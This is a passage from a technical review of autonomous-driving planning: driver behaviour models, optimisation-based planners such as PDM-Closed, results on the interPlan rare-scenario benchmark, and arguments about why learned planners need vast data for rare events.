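The second family starts from what a driver wants. The engineer writes a reward function, which gives each possible action a score for things like progress, comfort and distance from other cars. The noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, then turns the scores into probabilities:

- P(action) = exp(β × reward of the action) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all available actions

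The number β controls how reliably the driver picks the best action. At zero, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the driver gets closer to always picking the best one.

Suppose a robotaxi begins to merge ahead of a driver who can either brake or hold speed. Braking carries a penalty of 1 point for lost time, and holding speed carries a penalty of 3 points for the risk of a collision. With β at 2, the chance that the driver holds speed is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8%.

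Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner around a model of this type. Earlier planners usually predicted where other cars would go and kept out of the way, which made them overly cautious. Sadigh's team wanted the car to account for people's responses to it. They wrote the human's reward as a weighted sum of features, R_H = w · φ. Engineers code these features by hand, which can include distances to the road edges, lane boundaries and other cars (Sadigh, 2020, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*). The team learned the weights w from people driving in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that best explains someone's behaviour.

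The planner then solves one optimisation inside another:

- the human's response to a plan = the human actions that maximise R_H, given the car's plan
- the car's plan = the car actions that maximise the car's own reward, given the human's response

For each candidate merge, the planner works out the human's best response. If R_H puts a heavy weight on avoiding collisions, that response is to brake, so merging ahead looks safe and quick. The planner produced behaviour that nobody had coded by hand. It merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get the other driver to go first. In user studies, people tended to respond as planned.

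The model treats people as noisy when it learns their weights, but Sadigh and colleagues' planner uses only the driver's single best response, so it ignores the 1.8% chance that the driver holds speed.

### When the reward leaves something out

A larger error arises when the reward function omits something that affects the person's choice. If the earlier driver with β at 2 has not noticed the robotaxi, braking still loses 1 point, but holding speed now loses none because the driver does not foresee a collision. The chance of holding speed becomes 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. The driver is as rational as before, but the model is wrong because it has no term for attention.

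*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small drone flying near a person on foot. The drone's model scores each step by the total distance to a known goal, so it predicts a nearly straight walk. If β is 10 per metre, a step that adds half a metre to the route is only e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, as likely as the direct one. When the person walks around a coffee spill that is not in the model, the model therefore treats a sensible detour as almost impossible. In another example, the person avoids an obstacle that the drone has not detected, and the drone comes dangerously close to the person.

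Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues addressed one of the missing variables in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018). Their car estimated a driver's style and attention during the encounter. It could make small probing moves, such as inching forward at a junction, and watch the reaction, which worked better than passively observing the driver. In an example from Sadigh's 2020 summary, the car does not merge if it senses that the other driver is distracted. The method helps with distraction because the engineers included it in the model, but it cannot estimate variables they left out.

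The formula has another weakness, which no choice of reward removes. As *LESS is More* (2020) explains, the Boltzmann model comes from econometrics, where people choose between separate options, whereas a car's possible paths form a continuum. If a driver can brake behind a van or pass it on the left, with equal reward, the formula gives each a 50% chance. If the engineer lists three almost identical ways of passing instead of one, the chance of passing rises to 75%, though nothing about the driver has changed.

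### People who misjudge risk

A driver model can predict wrongly even when its list of rewards is complete, because people do not always choose the option with the best average outcome. The Boltzmann formula always gives the better option a higher probability, so with two options it can never predict that most people will choose the worse one.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, tested an alternative based on Cumulative Prospect Theory, a model of risky choice from behavioural economics. It distorts both rewards and probabilities before applying the Boltzmann formula:

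- perceived value of a gain R = R^α; of a loss of size L = −λL^β′
- perceived probability of a loss = p^δ′ / (p^δ′ + (1 − p)^δ′)^(1/δ′)

The first line makes large amounts feel less than proportionally large, and λ above 1 makes losses weigh more than gains. The second exaggerates small probabilities. With δ′ at 0.7, for example, a 5% risk feels like about 11%. (The primes distinguish these parameters from the β and δ above.)

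The team asked 30 American drivers, recruited online, to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, but stopping would make them late and also bring a fine. The light had either a 95% or a 5% chance of turning red. The team also varied how much the drivers knew about that chance and whether they had eight seconds or unlimited time to answer.

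Most people chose to stop in every condition. When the risk was 95%, stopping was the better choice, and the risk-aware and noisily rational models predicted people's choices about equally well. When the risk was 5%, accelerating had the better average outcome. Suppose stopping meant a $40 fine for lateness, while accelerating cost $25 on average. If the 5% risk feels like 11%, accelerating seems to cost about $55, so stopping looks better. Only the risk-aware model could represent this overestimate. Across all conditions, the average mismatch between predicted and actual choices was −5.7 for the risk-aware model and −3.3 for the noisily rational model, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. Almost all of the risk-aware model's advantage came from the 5% cases.

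The study shows that ordinary people can depart from the Boltzmann model in a consistent direction, but it is weaker evidence about driving. The participants answered a survey about imaginary fines and did not drive. The team fitted both models to the answers and scored them on the same answers, which favours the model with more parameters. The error was also on the safe side. People were more cautious than predicted, so a robotaxi waiting to turn left across their path would have lost some time. The dangerous case is a driver who speeds up to beat the light, and the evidence for the risk-aware model in that case came from simulated choices.

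When one option was clearly better, people chose it 93% of the time. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models differ most when the options have similar average rewards. A driver merging into a tight gap or approaching a yellow light can face such a choice, so the noisily rational model may be least reliable when a planner most needs a prediction.

### What the failures have in common

Hand-built driver models have few parameters, which engineers set using ordinary traffic. Treiber and colleagues worked with one-minute averages from motorway detectors, treated all vehicles as identical, and varied only the time gap to match different sites. Such averages contain almost no information about what a driver does in the two seconds after a cut-in. Adding parameters can help, but Kwon and colleagues warn that a more flexible model can overfit when data are scarce, as they always are for rare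 situations.

Missing variables cause errors that better fitting cannot remove. The Intelligent Driver Model responds only to the car directly ahead. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) traced four simulated collisions to cars running on this model that ignored a vehicle in a lane about to merge with theirs. The model also omits eye contact, hand signals and the driver's view of the road.

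The standard models also leave out distraction and deliberate rule-breaking. In the 2008 paper's example, a driver is travelling at 50 km/h, 50 metres from a yellow light. Steady braking at about 1.9 m/s² would stop the car in time, but the Intelligent Driver Model starts by braking at about 3.6 m/s². The paper's rule compares that figure with a limit on safe braking, so the simulated driver stops if the limit is 4 m/s² and drives on if it is 2 m/s². Neither setting represents someone who has not noticed the light. According to the paper, traffic-safety simulation needs to describe human perception and reaction "with all its weak points", but no general method for doing so existed at the time.

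Finally, these models often treat road users' mistakes as independent. Kesting and colleagues suggest representing the variety of drivers by drawing each one's parameters at random, within about 20% of typical values. That makes some drivers more aggressive than others, but it does not make them all fail for the same reason. Suppose two drivers each have a 1% chance of failing to see a robotaxi. If the failures are independent, both happen together in 0.01% of encounters. Now suppose that low sun dazzles drivers in 1% of encounters and gives each a 50% chance of missing the car, while in the other 99% the chance is 0.5%. Each driver still fails about 1% of the time overall, but the chance that both fail is much higher:

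- 1% × 50% × 50% + 99% × 0.5% × 0.5% ≈ 0.25%

A planner that relies on the second driver to make room if the first does not would underestimate the danger by a factor of 25.

### Why engineers still use them

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, accept that a robot's assumptions about people "inevitably will be" wrong in practice. Hand-built models should therefore be judged by how wrong they are compared with the alternatives, and in ordinary traffic they do well. The Intelligent Driver Model reproduces the stop-and-go waves that travel backwards through motorway jams at about 15 km/h, although Treiber and Kesting note that the simulated waves are too close together. A planner using this model beat the learned planners in Dauner and colleagues' closed-loop tests, but Hallgarten and colleagues found that its score fell from 77 out of 100 to 31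 on a set of rarer situations. These scores measure how well the model drives a car, so they are only indirect evidence of how well it predicts people.

Hand-built driver models need little computing power. In 2000, an ordinary workstation could simulate about 100,000 vehicles in real time. Kwon and colleagues write that models learned directly from data usually need much more data than hand-built ones.

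The greatest advantage of hand-built driver models is that an engineer can see why they fail. In the cut-in, an engineer can work through the calculation by hand, find the squared term responsible and check whether a correction fixes it. The 2009 correction needed only one new parameter, and a version of it was already running in test cars. Engineers can also list what a model leaves out, such as reaction time or attention, before a car meets a situation where the omission matters.

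## Why do optimisation-based planners fail in rare situations?

Even when a driver model predicts traffic reasonably well, a planner that searches for the best path under that model can still choose badly. Several times a second, an optimisation-based planner solves a problem of this form:

- chosen path = the path π in the set Π with the lowest cost J(π, Ŷ)
- subject to constraints, such as staying on the road and within the car's steering and braking limits

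Π is the set of candidate paths, J is the cost function, and Ŷ is the predicted movement of everyone else. The car drives the first fraction of a second of the chosen path, and then the planner starts again with new readings. The chosen path is the best in Π, as measured by J, only if Ŷ comes true.

### PDM-Closed, step by step

PDM-Closed did the short-range planning in the entry that beat 24 other teams in the 2023 nuPlan challenge. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Predictive Driver Model*, describe one cycle:

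1. It finds the shortest sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centreline as its guide.
2. It extends its constant-velocity forecast eight seconds ahead and treats a red light as a stationary object.
3. It generates its fifteen candidates by running the Intelligent Driver Model along the centreline and along lines one metre to either side, aiming for 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the speed limit.
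4. It simulates each candidate, including the errors the car makes when following a planned line.
5. It scores the simulated paths and outputs the best one, or an emergency stop if even that path would soon hit something.

Maximising a score is the same as minimising a cost with the sign reversed. The score here is a product:

- score = no at-fault collision × on the road × right direction × weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort

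Progress is scored relative to the other candidates, so the one that gets furthest without breaking any of the first three rules receives full marks. The team left out nuPlan's penalty for making no progress because calculating it requires a recording of what the human driver did.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the emergency stop works only below 5 m/s and brakes at about 4 m/s², half of what tyres can deliver.

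In ordinary traffic, no single part of the planner is critical. Dauner and colleagues found that the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways offsets, to 88 without the range of speeds and to 86 without the forecast.

### The right manoeuvre is not a candidate

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the middle of the robotaxi's lane, and both vehicles are 2 metres wide. If the robotaxi moves one metre sideways, they still overlap by a metre. None of PDM-Closed's fifteen candidates gets past, so the planner picks one that stops behind the van, even if the next lane is empty.

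Since no candidate passes the van, the one that gets closest to its bumper receives the maximum score for progress, so the score gives no sign of a problem.

Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that their planner cannot change lanes. They explain that attempts often ended in collisions while the car was between two lanes, which nuPlan penalises heavily. An engineer can add lane changes to the planner's list of manoeuvres, but each addition takes computing time and covers only a manoeuvre that someone thought of. Planners that adjust a path continuously have a similar limit, because the search often ends at the best path near its starting guess.

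### The cost function forbids the right answer

Now suppose an engineer adds a candidate that overtakes the van through the oncoming lane, which is clear. It is comfortable and safe, and it makes good progress, but it breaks the rule on direction:

- overtake: 1 × 1 × 0 × 1.00 = 0
- wait: 1 × 1 × 1 × 1.00 = 1

Waiting still gets the full progress score, because progress is measured only against paths that break no rules. The car would stay behind the van indefinitely.

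*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan et al., 2026) criticises PDM-Closed for strict penalties that block necessary evasive manoeuvres. Its planner, RAD, reduces the penalties for leaving the lane or driving on the wrong side when it detects a blockage. If the direction factor rises to 0.7 and the planner measures progress against the overtaking path, waiting scores zero for progress. With weights of 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision and 2 for comfort, waiting scores 7/12 overall, or 0.58, and the car overtakes.

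The decision then depends on recognising a blockage. A queue at a red light can look much like a row of parked cars, and overtaking the queue on the wrong side would be dangerous.

A cost function can also lack a term that matters. Hallgarten and colleagues describe a simulation in which PDM-Closed swerved around pedestrians at high speed when it should have stopped. Its score covers collisions and time to collision, but not how fast the car passes a person it narrowly misses. Waymo's recalls over school buses and construction zones involved similar errors of priority, although the filings don't include the type of planner.

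### The optimizer's curse

Errors in the cost estimates do not cancel out when a planner picks the lowest one. Smith and Winkler, who study decision analysis, named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006:

- estimated cost = true cost + error, where the error averages zero for each path
- average estimated cost of the chosen path ≤ average true cost of the chosen path

Suppose fifteen paths all have a true cost of 10, and the estimates of that cost have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest estimate will average about 6.5. With sixty paths it will average about 5.4, although the chosen path's true cost is still 10. In a real planner the effect is smaller, because all the paths are evaluated using the same forecast and share much of its error.

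The curse becomes dangerous when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose waiting behind the van has a true cost of 5 and merging ahead of another car has a true cost of 8. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, merging has the lower estimated cost about once in 100,000 decisions. If the estimate for merging has a standard deviation of 3, because the planner has a poor model of how the other driver will react, merging has the lower estimated cost about 16% of the time. Driver models tend to be least accurate in rare situations, so a planner is most likely to choose a bad path in those situations because it has underestimated the path's cost.

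Hallgarten and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a planner that combined the Intelligent Driver Model with MOBIL. Some of its lane changes ended in collisions because it wrongly expected cars approaching from behind to brake. The planner by Sadigh and colleagues can make the same error, since it searches for the plan that gets the most useful response from its model of the human.

Direct measurements of the curse in driving are harder to find. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) increased the number of PDM-Closed's lane-following candidates from 15 to 60, and the planner's score in ordinary traffic fell from 92.3 to 91.3. The curse could have caused this small drop, but so could other things, and the team did not test for the curse.

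Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior expectation, pulling noisier estimates further. To do this, a planner would need to know how noisy its estimates are, which is hard to judge for a situation missing from the data.

### The freezing robot problem

A planner that does allow for uncertainty can fail in the opposite way. In 2010, Trautman and Krause described the freezing robot problem, which affects robots moving through crowds. The further ahead the robot forecasts, the larger the area each person might occupy, until every path seems blocked and the robot stops.

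The same thing can happen in a merge. Suppose the cars in the next lane have 35 metres between them. The robotaxi needs 15 metres, made up of its own length of 5 metres and a 5-metre margin at each end. If the car in front of the gap might brake and the car behind might accelerate, both at rate a, the space they are sure to leave after t seconds is:

- space = 35 − at²

For a merge that takes four seconds, allowing for 1 m/s² leaves 19 metres, which is enough. Allowing for 2 m/s² leaves 3 metres, which is too little. The same is true of every other gap in the row, so the robotaxi waits until the traffic thins out. This problem is especially severe with worst-case prediction sets, which include every movement within assumed limits.

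Trautman and Krause argued that the robot has to model how people make room for one another, and that better forecasts of each person separately would not solve the problem. But a planner that relies on this cooperation will choose paths that are safe only if the other driver gives way, which is how the MOBIL planner crashed.

*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off. Planners that predict first and then plan tend to be too cautious because they treat the prediction as fixed. Planners that optimise everyone's movements together can be overconfident because they often assume other drivers will comply.

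PDM-Closed gets stuck because none of its candidate trajectories goes around the obstacle. From outside the car, this looks the same as a freeze caused by forecast uncertainty, but PDM-Closed uses a single forecast with no uncertainty attached.

### The interPlan benchmark

Ordinary nuPlan scenarios rarely expose these weaknesses. Hallgarten and colleagues found that PDM-Closed scored below 60 in 51 of the 1,118 standard test scenarios. Simulator errors caused 28 of these low scores, for example by starting the car off the road or making another car run a red light. Another 13 came from basic errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line. None of these scenarios required the car to negotiate a lane change with other traffic.

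The team therefore built interPlan (2024) by altering recorded scenarios. It has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types. The team added cones, parked cars, crashed cars and stopped buses, and made pedestrians step out as the self-driving car approached. For the lane-change scenarios, they moved the destination to another lane and added light, medium or heavy traffic. Some simulated drivers brake as soon as the self-driving car enters their lane, while others react only once it has fully merged. The learned planners had trained only on ordinary nuPlan data.

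The score is a weighted average of comfort, speeding, progress, time to collision and the share of required lane changes completed. It drops to zero if the car causes a collision, exceeds the limits for leaving the road or driving the wrong way, or gets stuck behind an obstacle. The team switched off the wrong-way penalty for overtaking and accident scenarios, where the car has to use the oncoming lane.

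| Planner | Ordinary traffic | interPlan | Roadworks | Accident | Jaywalker | Nudge past parked car | Overtake | Lane change: light / medium / heavy traffic | Goal lane reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 29 / 0 | 30% |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 / 16 / 44 | 17% |
| GameFormer (learned) | 75 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 20 / 21 | 30% |
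| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 25 | 13 | 0 | 56 | 36 | 8 | 29 / 29 / 26 | 40% |
| DTPP (learned) | 73 | 25 | 18 | 18 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 40 / 36 / 34 | 33% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 77 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 61 / 61 / 61 | 0% |
| Same, with MOBIL | 75 | 31 | 21 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 71 / 21 / 70 | 52% |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 42 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 74 | 9 | 62 / 62 / 62 | 0% |

Seven of the eight planners scored zero at accident sites. To get past the crashed cars, a planner has to treat them as an obstacle that will not move. PDM-Closed stopped behind them. The eighth planner, DTPP, uses a learned cost function to choose among sampled paths. It scored 18 because it sometimes changed lanes in time.

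PDM-Closed got past the parked car in only one of the ten overtaking scenarios, the easiest, which had no oncoming traffic. PDM-Open got past too, but only because it failed to follow a bend and missed the car by accident.

A more elaborate planner can do worse than a simple one. In the jaywalker scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 48, below the plain Intelligent Driver Model's 66, even though it uses that model's formula to generate its candidates. PDM-Closed looked only two seconds ahead when comparing speeds, and in two scenarios a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range.

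### Why PDM-Closed scored 42 without changing lanes

PDM-Closed never reached the goal lane, yet it earned 62 in each of the lane-change categories. It stayed in its own lane, drove smoothly and hit nobody, so it lost only the marks for completing the lane changes. The overall score is the average of the eight categories:

- (18 + 0 + 48 + 74 + 9 + 62 + 62 + 62) / 8 ≈ 42
- contribution of the lane-change scenarios: (62 + 62 + 62) / 8 ≈ 23

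More than half of PDM-Closed's total score therefore came from scenarios where the car did not do what the route required. If missing the goal lane had meant a score of zero, PDM-Closed would have scored about 19.

The benchmark also gives little reward for attempting a lane change. With MOBIL, the Intelligent Driver Model reached the goal lane 52% of the time but caused collisions in 20% of the lane-change scenarios, and its overall score remained at 31. A heavy penalty for collisions makes sense, because missing a turn is much better for a passenger than crashing. But the overall score does not distinguish a planner that can handle a lane change from one that never attempts it.

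### Which changes raised the scores

SPDM, a version of PDM-Closed by Distelzweig and colleagues, is the cleanest test of the missing-manoeuvre explanation. It keeps the original forecasts and scoring method but adds paths into the other lanes along the route. With 60 candidates each, PDM-Closed scored 43 on interPlan using only lane-following paths, while SPDM, whose candidates included lane changes, scored 64. In ordinary traffic, SPDM scored less than a point below PDM-Closed.

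A learned model does not necessarily propose better candidate paths. The team used PDM-Closed's scoring to choose among 15 paths from various learned planners, and most did worse than PDM-Closed's own set. Diffusion-ES, which improves paths through repeated random changes, scored 57 when it started from PDM-Closed's candidates but 35 when it started from its own.

The team also gave several planners perfect predictions, meaning the true future movements of other road users. All four learned systems scored lower on interPlan with these predictions than without them, and DTPP's score fell from 37 to 25. The team could not test PDM-Closed this way in reacting traffic, because what other cars do depends on the path the planner chooses. With recorded traffic in ordinary scenarios, perfect predictions raised its score by only one point.

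Prediction errors may still cause harm on real roads. The simulated cars mostly follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and a constant-velocity forecast is already close to what they do over short periods. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that replacing wrong predictions inside learned driving models with correct ones often improved the plans.

*SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combines PDM-Closed with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into possible paths. It scores both planners' paths in the same way. If one planner's score is poor, the system uses the other. If both are poor, it uses the diffusion model to look for a way out, and if both are acceptable, it considers their recent record. It scored 64 overall on interPlan, with 78 for overtaking and 44 at accident sites.

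Most of this gain came from the new paths, since the learned part alone scored 62 and the rule-based part alone scored 40. The lane-change scores of 63 and 64 barely improved on PDM-Closed's 62, which suggests that SAH-Drive still seldom reached the goal lane. Halving the network's width lowered the overall score to 53 and doubling it lowered the score to 56, so some of the lead may come from choosing the width that worked best on these 80 scenarios.

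*Mosaic* also chooses between PDM-Closed and a learned planner, but first rejects any path that would cause a collision within two seconds. If it rejects both planners' paths, the car makes an emergency stop, braking at 8 m/s². Le Large and colleagues report a score of 54, compared with 41 and 44 for the two planners alone. The safety check uses PDM-Closed's constant-velocity forecast, so it can miss the same sudden manoeuvres.

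**BIBeR** tackles the trade-off between freezing and overconfidence. It takes SPDM's candidates for the robotaxi and five predicted paths for each nearby vehicle, then treats the encounter as a game in which each driver responds to the others. Over ten rounds, it updates the weight of every path:

- new weight = old weight × exp(c × reward)

The reward falls if a path conflicts with the likely paths of others, and rises with progress and comfort. The number c is BIBeR's confidence that a driver is responding as the game predicts. It rises if the game matched the driver's latest movement better than the original prediction did, and falls if it matched worse.

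Suppose a driver behind a merging robotaxi is equally likely to brake or hold speed, and the rewards are −0.5 for braking and −2 for holding speed. With c at 1, one round raises the predicted chance of braking to 82%. With c at 0.1, it rises only to 54%, so the robotaxi relies less on the driver making room.

How much modelling interaction helps depends on the simulated traffic. In the standard test, where the other cars use the Intelligent Driver Model, BIBeR scored 84.5 on interPlan's lane-change scenarios and SPDM, which plans without the game, scored 84.1. When Distelzweig and colleagues replaced that traffic with a learned model that drives more like people, BIBeR fell to 70 and SPDM to 63. SPDM's 21-point drop shows how much a good interPlan score can depend on unusually predictable traffic.

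RAD made the largest gain among the rule-based planners, scoring 72. It updates its lane options at every step, adds neighbouring and oncoming lanes, and includes a library of paths taken from human driving. It also rewards getting closer to the destination and relaxes some rules when the road is blocked. LAD, a planner built on a language model, scored 40 on its own. Adding it to RAD raised RAD's score to 74, a difference equivalent to fewer than two of the 80 scenarios.

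Results for recent learned planners vary widely. *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports 38 for a diffusion planner, while *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports 71 for a planner trained by self-play, in which copies of the planner drive alongside one another in simulation.

| Planner | Year | Kind | interPlan score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 2023 | optimisation-based | 42 |
| BIBeR | 2025 | optimisation-based, with a game | 60 |
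| SPDM | 2025 | optimisation-based | 64 |
| SAH-Drive | 2025 | hybrid | 64 |
| ExecDiffuser | 2026 | learned | 38 |
| LAD | 2026 | learned | 40 |
| Mosaic | 2026 | hybrid | 54 |
| TerraTransfer++ | 2026 | learned | 71 |
| RAD | 2026 | optimisation-based | 72 |
| RAD-LAD | 2026 | hybrid | 74 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty in these benchmarks is geometric, and that a planner can often overcome it by changing lanes. They expect rules to be less useful where right of way is ambiguous or a driver has to interpret social norms. RAD's results support the first claim, but its designers knew which kinds of scenario the benchmark contained. Using neighbouring lanes helps in the lane-change scenarios, using the oncoming lane helps with overtaking, and relaxing the rules helps with blocked roads. RAD's score is therefore weaker evidence of how it would handle obstacles that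 nobody anticipated.

Newer tests still have this limitation. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) introduces InterPlan-LongTail, a variant focused on dangerous situations that a planner can still recover from. It again uses jaywalkers, accident sites, construction zones, overtaking and lane changes.

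## Do planners learned from data handle rare situations better?

A learned planner doesn't depend on an engineer to list its manoeuvres or decide how heavily to penalise crossing a lane marking. In principle it could learn from human drivers how to get around a stopped van, but learned planners score anywhere from 4 to 71 out of 100 on interPlan. Two mathematical arguments suggest that collecting more driving data, a common plan for improving these planners, is a slow way to learn about rare events.

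### How rare examples get lost in training

A neural network learns through many small corrections. For each training example, the software calculates a gradient, which shows in which direction and by how much to change each of the network's weights to improve its answer. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to match. If only a few examples in the batch contain anything useful, random variation in the rest can hide their effect on the average.

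Liu and Feng compare two ways of estimating the average gradient from the same data. The usual estimate uses every example. The rare-only estimate keeps the gradients from safety-critical events and sets all the others to zero. If safety-critical events make up a fraction p of the data, their theorem gives:

- variance of the usual estimate ≥ (1/p) × variance of the rare-only estimate

The theorem assumes that the gradients from ordinary examples average zero, so these examples add noise but no training signal. It also assumes that the squared gradients are as large, on average, for ordinary examples as for rare ones.

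The minimum ratio is inversely proportional to an event's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency raises it tenfold. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they express it in terms of "rarity", which they measure as a logarithm. An event that makes up one example in 1,000 has a rarity of 3, and one in 10,000 has a rarity of 4.

The theorem limits only the ratio between the two variances. For the usual variance itself to grow, the rare-only variance must not shrink as events get rarer, and Liu and Feng expect that it won't shrink much. A simple example shows that it can. Suppose every gradient is either +1 or −1. Ordinary examples give each value half the time, while rare examples always give +1. If one example in 1,000 is rare:

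- average gradient = 0.001
- variance per example, usual estimate ≈ 1
- variance per example, rare-only estimate ≈ 0.001

The usual estimate needs about a million examples before its random error is as small as the average gradient, while the rare-only estimate needs about 1,000. If the event becomes ten times rarer, the figures rise to 100 million and 10,000. The usual variance stays near 1, but the average gradient is ten times smaller, so the usual estimate needs a hundred times as much data.

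The two conditions are hard to meet at the same time. Liu and Feng expect the condition on size to hold best at the start of training, when the weights are random. But the planner is still learning a great deal from ordinary examples then, and their gradients average to zero only once it has learned ordinary driving. By then those gradients might also be small. Liu and Feng note that neither condition has to hold exactly, but the argument would be stronger with a reason for ordinary examples to stay noisy.

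### Why ordinary driving stays noisy

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) offers such a reason. Many driving situations have several correct answers, but a recording shows only one. Suppose half of all drivers pass a parked van and half wait behind it. A network that gives each choice a 50% chance is already right, but training on each new recording shifts it toward the choice that driver made. These updates cancel out on average, but they still make the network's weights fluctuate.

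The post analyses a small network that trains on one example at a time. Nine examples in ten are of a single common type with two equally correct answers. The rest are rare types with one correct answer each. For a rare type with probability p:

- signal after T steps ≈ p × T
- noise after T steps ≈ √(T/d)
- signal matches noise when T ≈ 1/(d × p²)

The signal grows steadily because every appearance of the rare type pushes the weights in the same direction. The noise grows more slowly, like a random walk, and is spread over d directions, where d is the number of values that describe each input, so only a small part of it affects any one rare type.

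If d is 1,000 and p is one in a million, the signal takes a billion steps to match the noise. If p falls to one in ten million, it takes 100 billion steps, the same hundredfold increase as in the example above. One factor of ten arises because the event occurs a tenth as often, and the other comes from the noise.

The estimate applies only while the neurons that handle rare types still respond to common examples, and the post does not show how long that lasts. In the finished network that the post describes, these neurons switch off when a common example appears. They receive no correction while they are off, so common examples would stop adding noise to their weights.

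### From one rare event to the whole tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that rare situations follow a Zipf distribution to get from the error on one event to overall error. The i-th most common situation has a probability proportional to 1/i^β, where β is greater than 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail.

Suppose a planner has learned every situation down to rank i and fails at all the rarer ones. Its remaining error, ε, is the total probability of everything below that rank:

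- ε ∝ i^(1−β)
- probability of the next situation to learn ∝ ε^(β/(β−1))
- training steps needed ∝ 1/(d × ε^(2β/(β−1)))

The number of training steps needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε⁴ when β is 2 and as 1/ε¹⁰ when β is 1.25. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many steps in the first case and 1,024 times as many in the second.

The post compares that exponent with the "Chinchilla law" for language models, which it gives as less than 0.1. The original Chinchilla paper reports something different. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula:

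- loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of word fragments in its training data. The exponent for data is 0.28, and it applies only to the part of the loss above a floor of 1.69. That changes the amount of extra data needed for a hundredfold improvement enormously:

- with an exponent of 0.1: 100^(1/0.1) = 10²⁰ times as much
- with an exponent of 0.28: 100^(1/0.28) ≈ 14 million times as much

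Collecting fourteen million times as much driving data is still infeasible, so a plan that relies on data alone fails even with the correction. But the correction removes the apparent match between the theory and practice. The formula needs a β of about 2.3 to produce the Chinchilla exponent of 0.28, but that exponent describes average error in predicting text, and the post gives no measurement of β for road situations.

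### Scenario boosting

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua run Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, so they have a commercial interest in showing that rivals cannot succeed by collecting data alone. In a companion post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, present Mobileye's remedy, which they call scenario boosting. It changes what training tries to minimise:

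- ordinary training: the average loss over all examples
- classic boosting: the loss on the worst single example
- scenario boosting: the average loss within the worst scenario

Their example is a fallen motorcyclist in the road. If this appears in one in ten million examples and the system gets it wrong 90% of the time, it adds only 0.00000009 to the average error, so ordinary training does almost nothing to correct it. Classic boosting would give it more weight, but would also give more weight to every mislabelled image, because one wrong label can produce the worst loss in the dataset. Scenario boosting instead averages the error over many variations of the same situation. That average is still 90% for the motorcyclist, but it is low for a mislabelled image if similar images are labelled correctly.

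Mobileye uses an in-house AI agent called Meteor to search its driving footage for more examples of a failure. The company first indexes millions of hours of driving, with a written description of each clip and scores for qualities such as visibility and rarity. Meteor then takes a failure from the training set and proposes a cause. In one example, it proposes that the system overlooks pedestrians when part of the body is hidden. It searches the index for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and tests the system on the results. If the error is well above average, Meteor accepts the explanation and sends the examples for training. A video generator can supply more variations where real footage runs out.

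By the formula in the first post, raising a scenario's frequency from one example in ten million to one in 1,000 would cut the required steps by a factor of 100 million. This estimate assumes the added examples are as varied as the real situation, and the post reports no measured improvement in driving.

Meteor also starts from failures in data that Mobileye already has, so it cannot find failures that this data doesn't reveal. The post calls the long tail "enumerable" with the right tools, but Koopman thinks the supply of edge cases is practically endless. Even a correctly identified failure may have several causes, as Waymo found when its cars kept passing school buses after the first fix.

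### Learning the example instead of the situation

Neither formula accounts for how varied the examples are, but experiments in simulation suggest that variety matters as much as the number of examples. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner of the same name to imitate the rule-based planner PDM-Lite in the CARLA driving simulator. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and roadworks, so faulty perception cannot explain its mistakes.

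On routes that test simpler driving, the student scored 74.7 and its rule-based teacher 73. On 20 long routes with 36 kinds of difficult scenario, the student scored only 28.6, while the teacher scored 61.6. When the team removed the town used for these long routes from the training data, and repeated other examples to keep the total the same, the student's score on them fell to 13.4. The drop probably came partly from the student being less familiar with the town and partly from the training data being less varied, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

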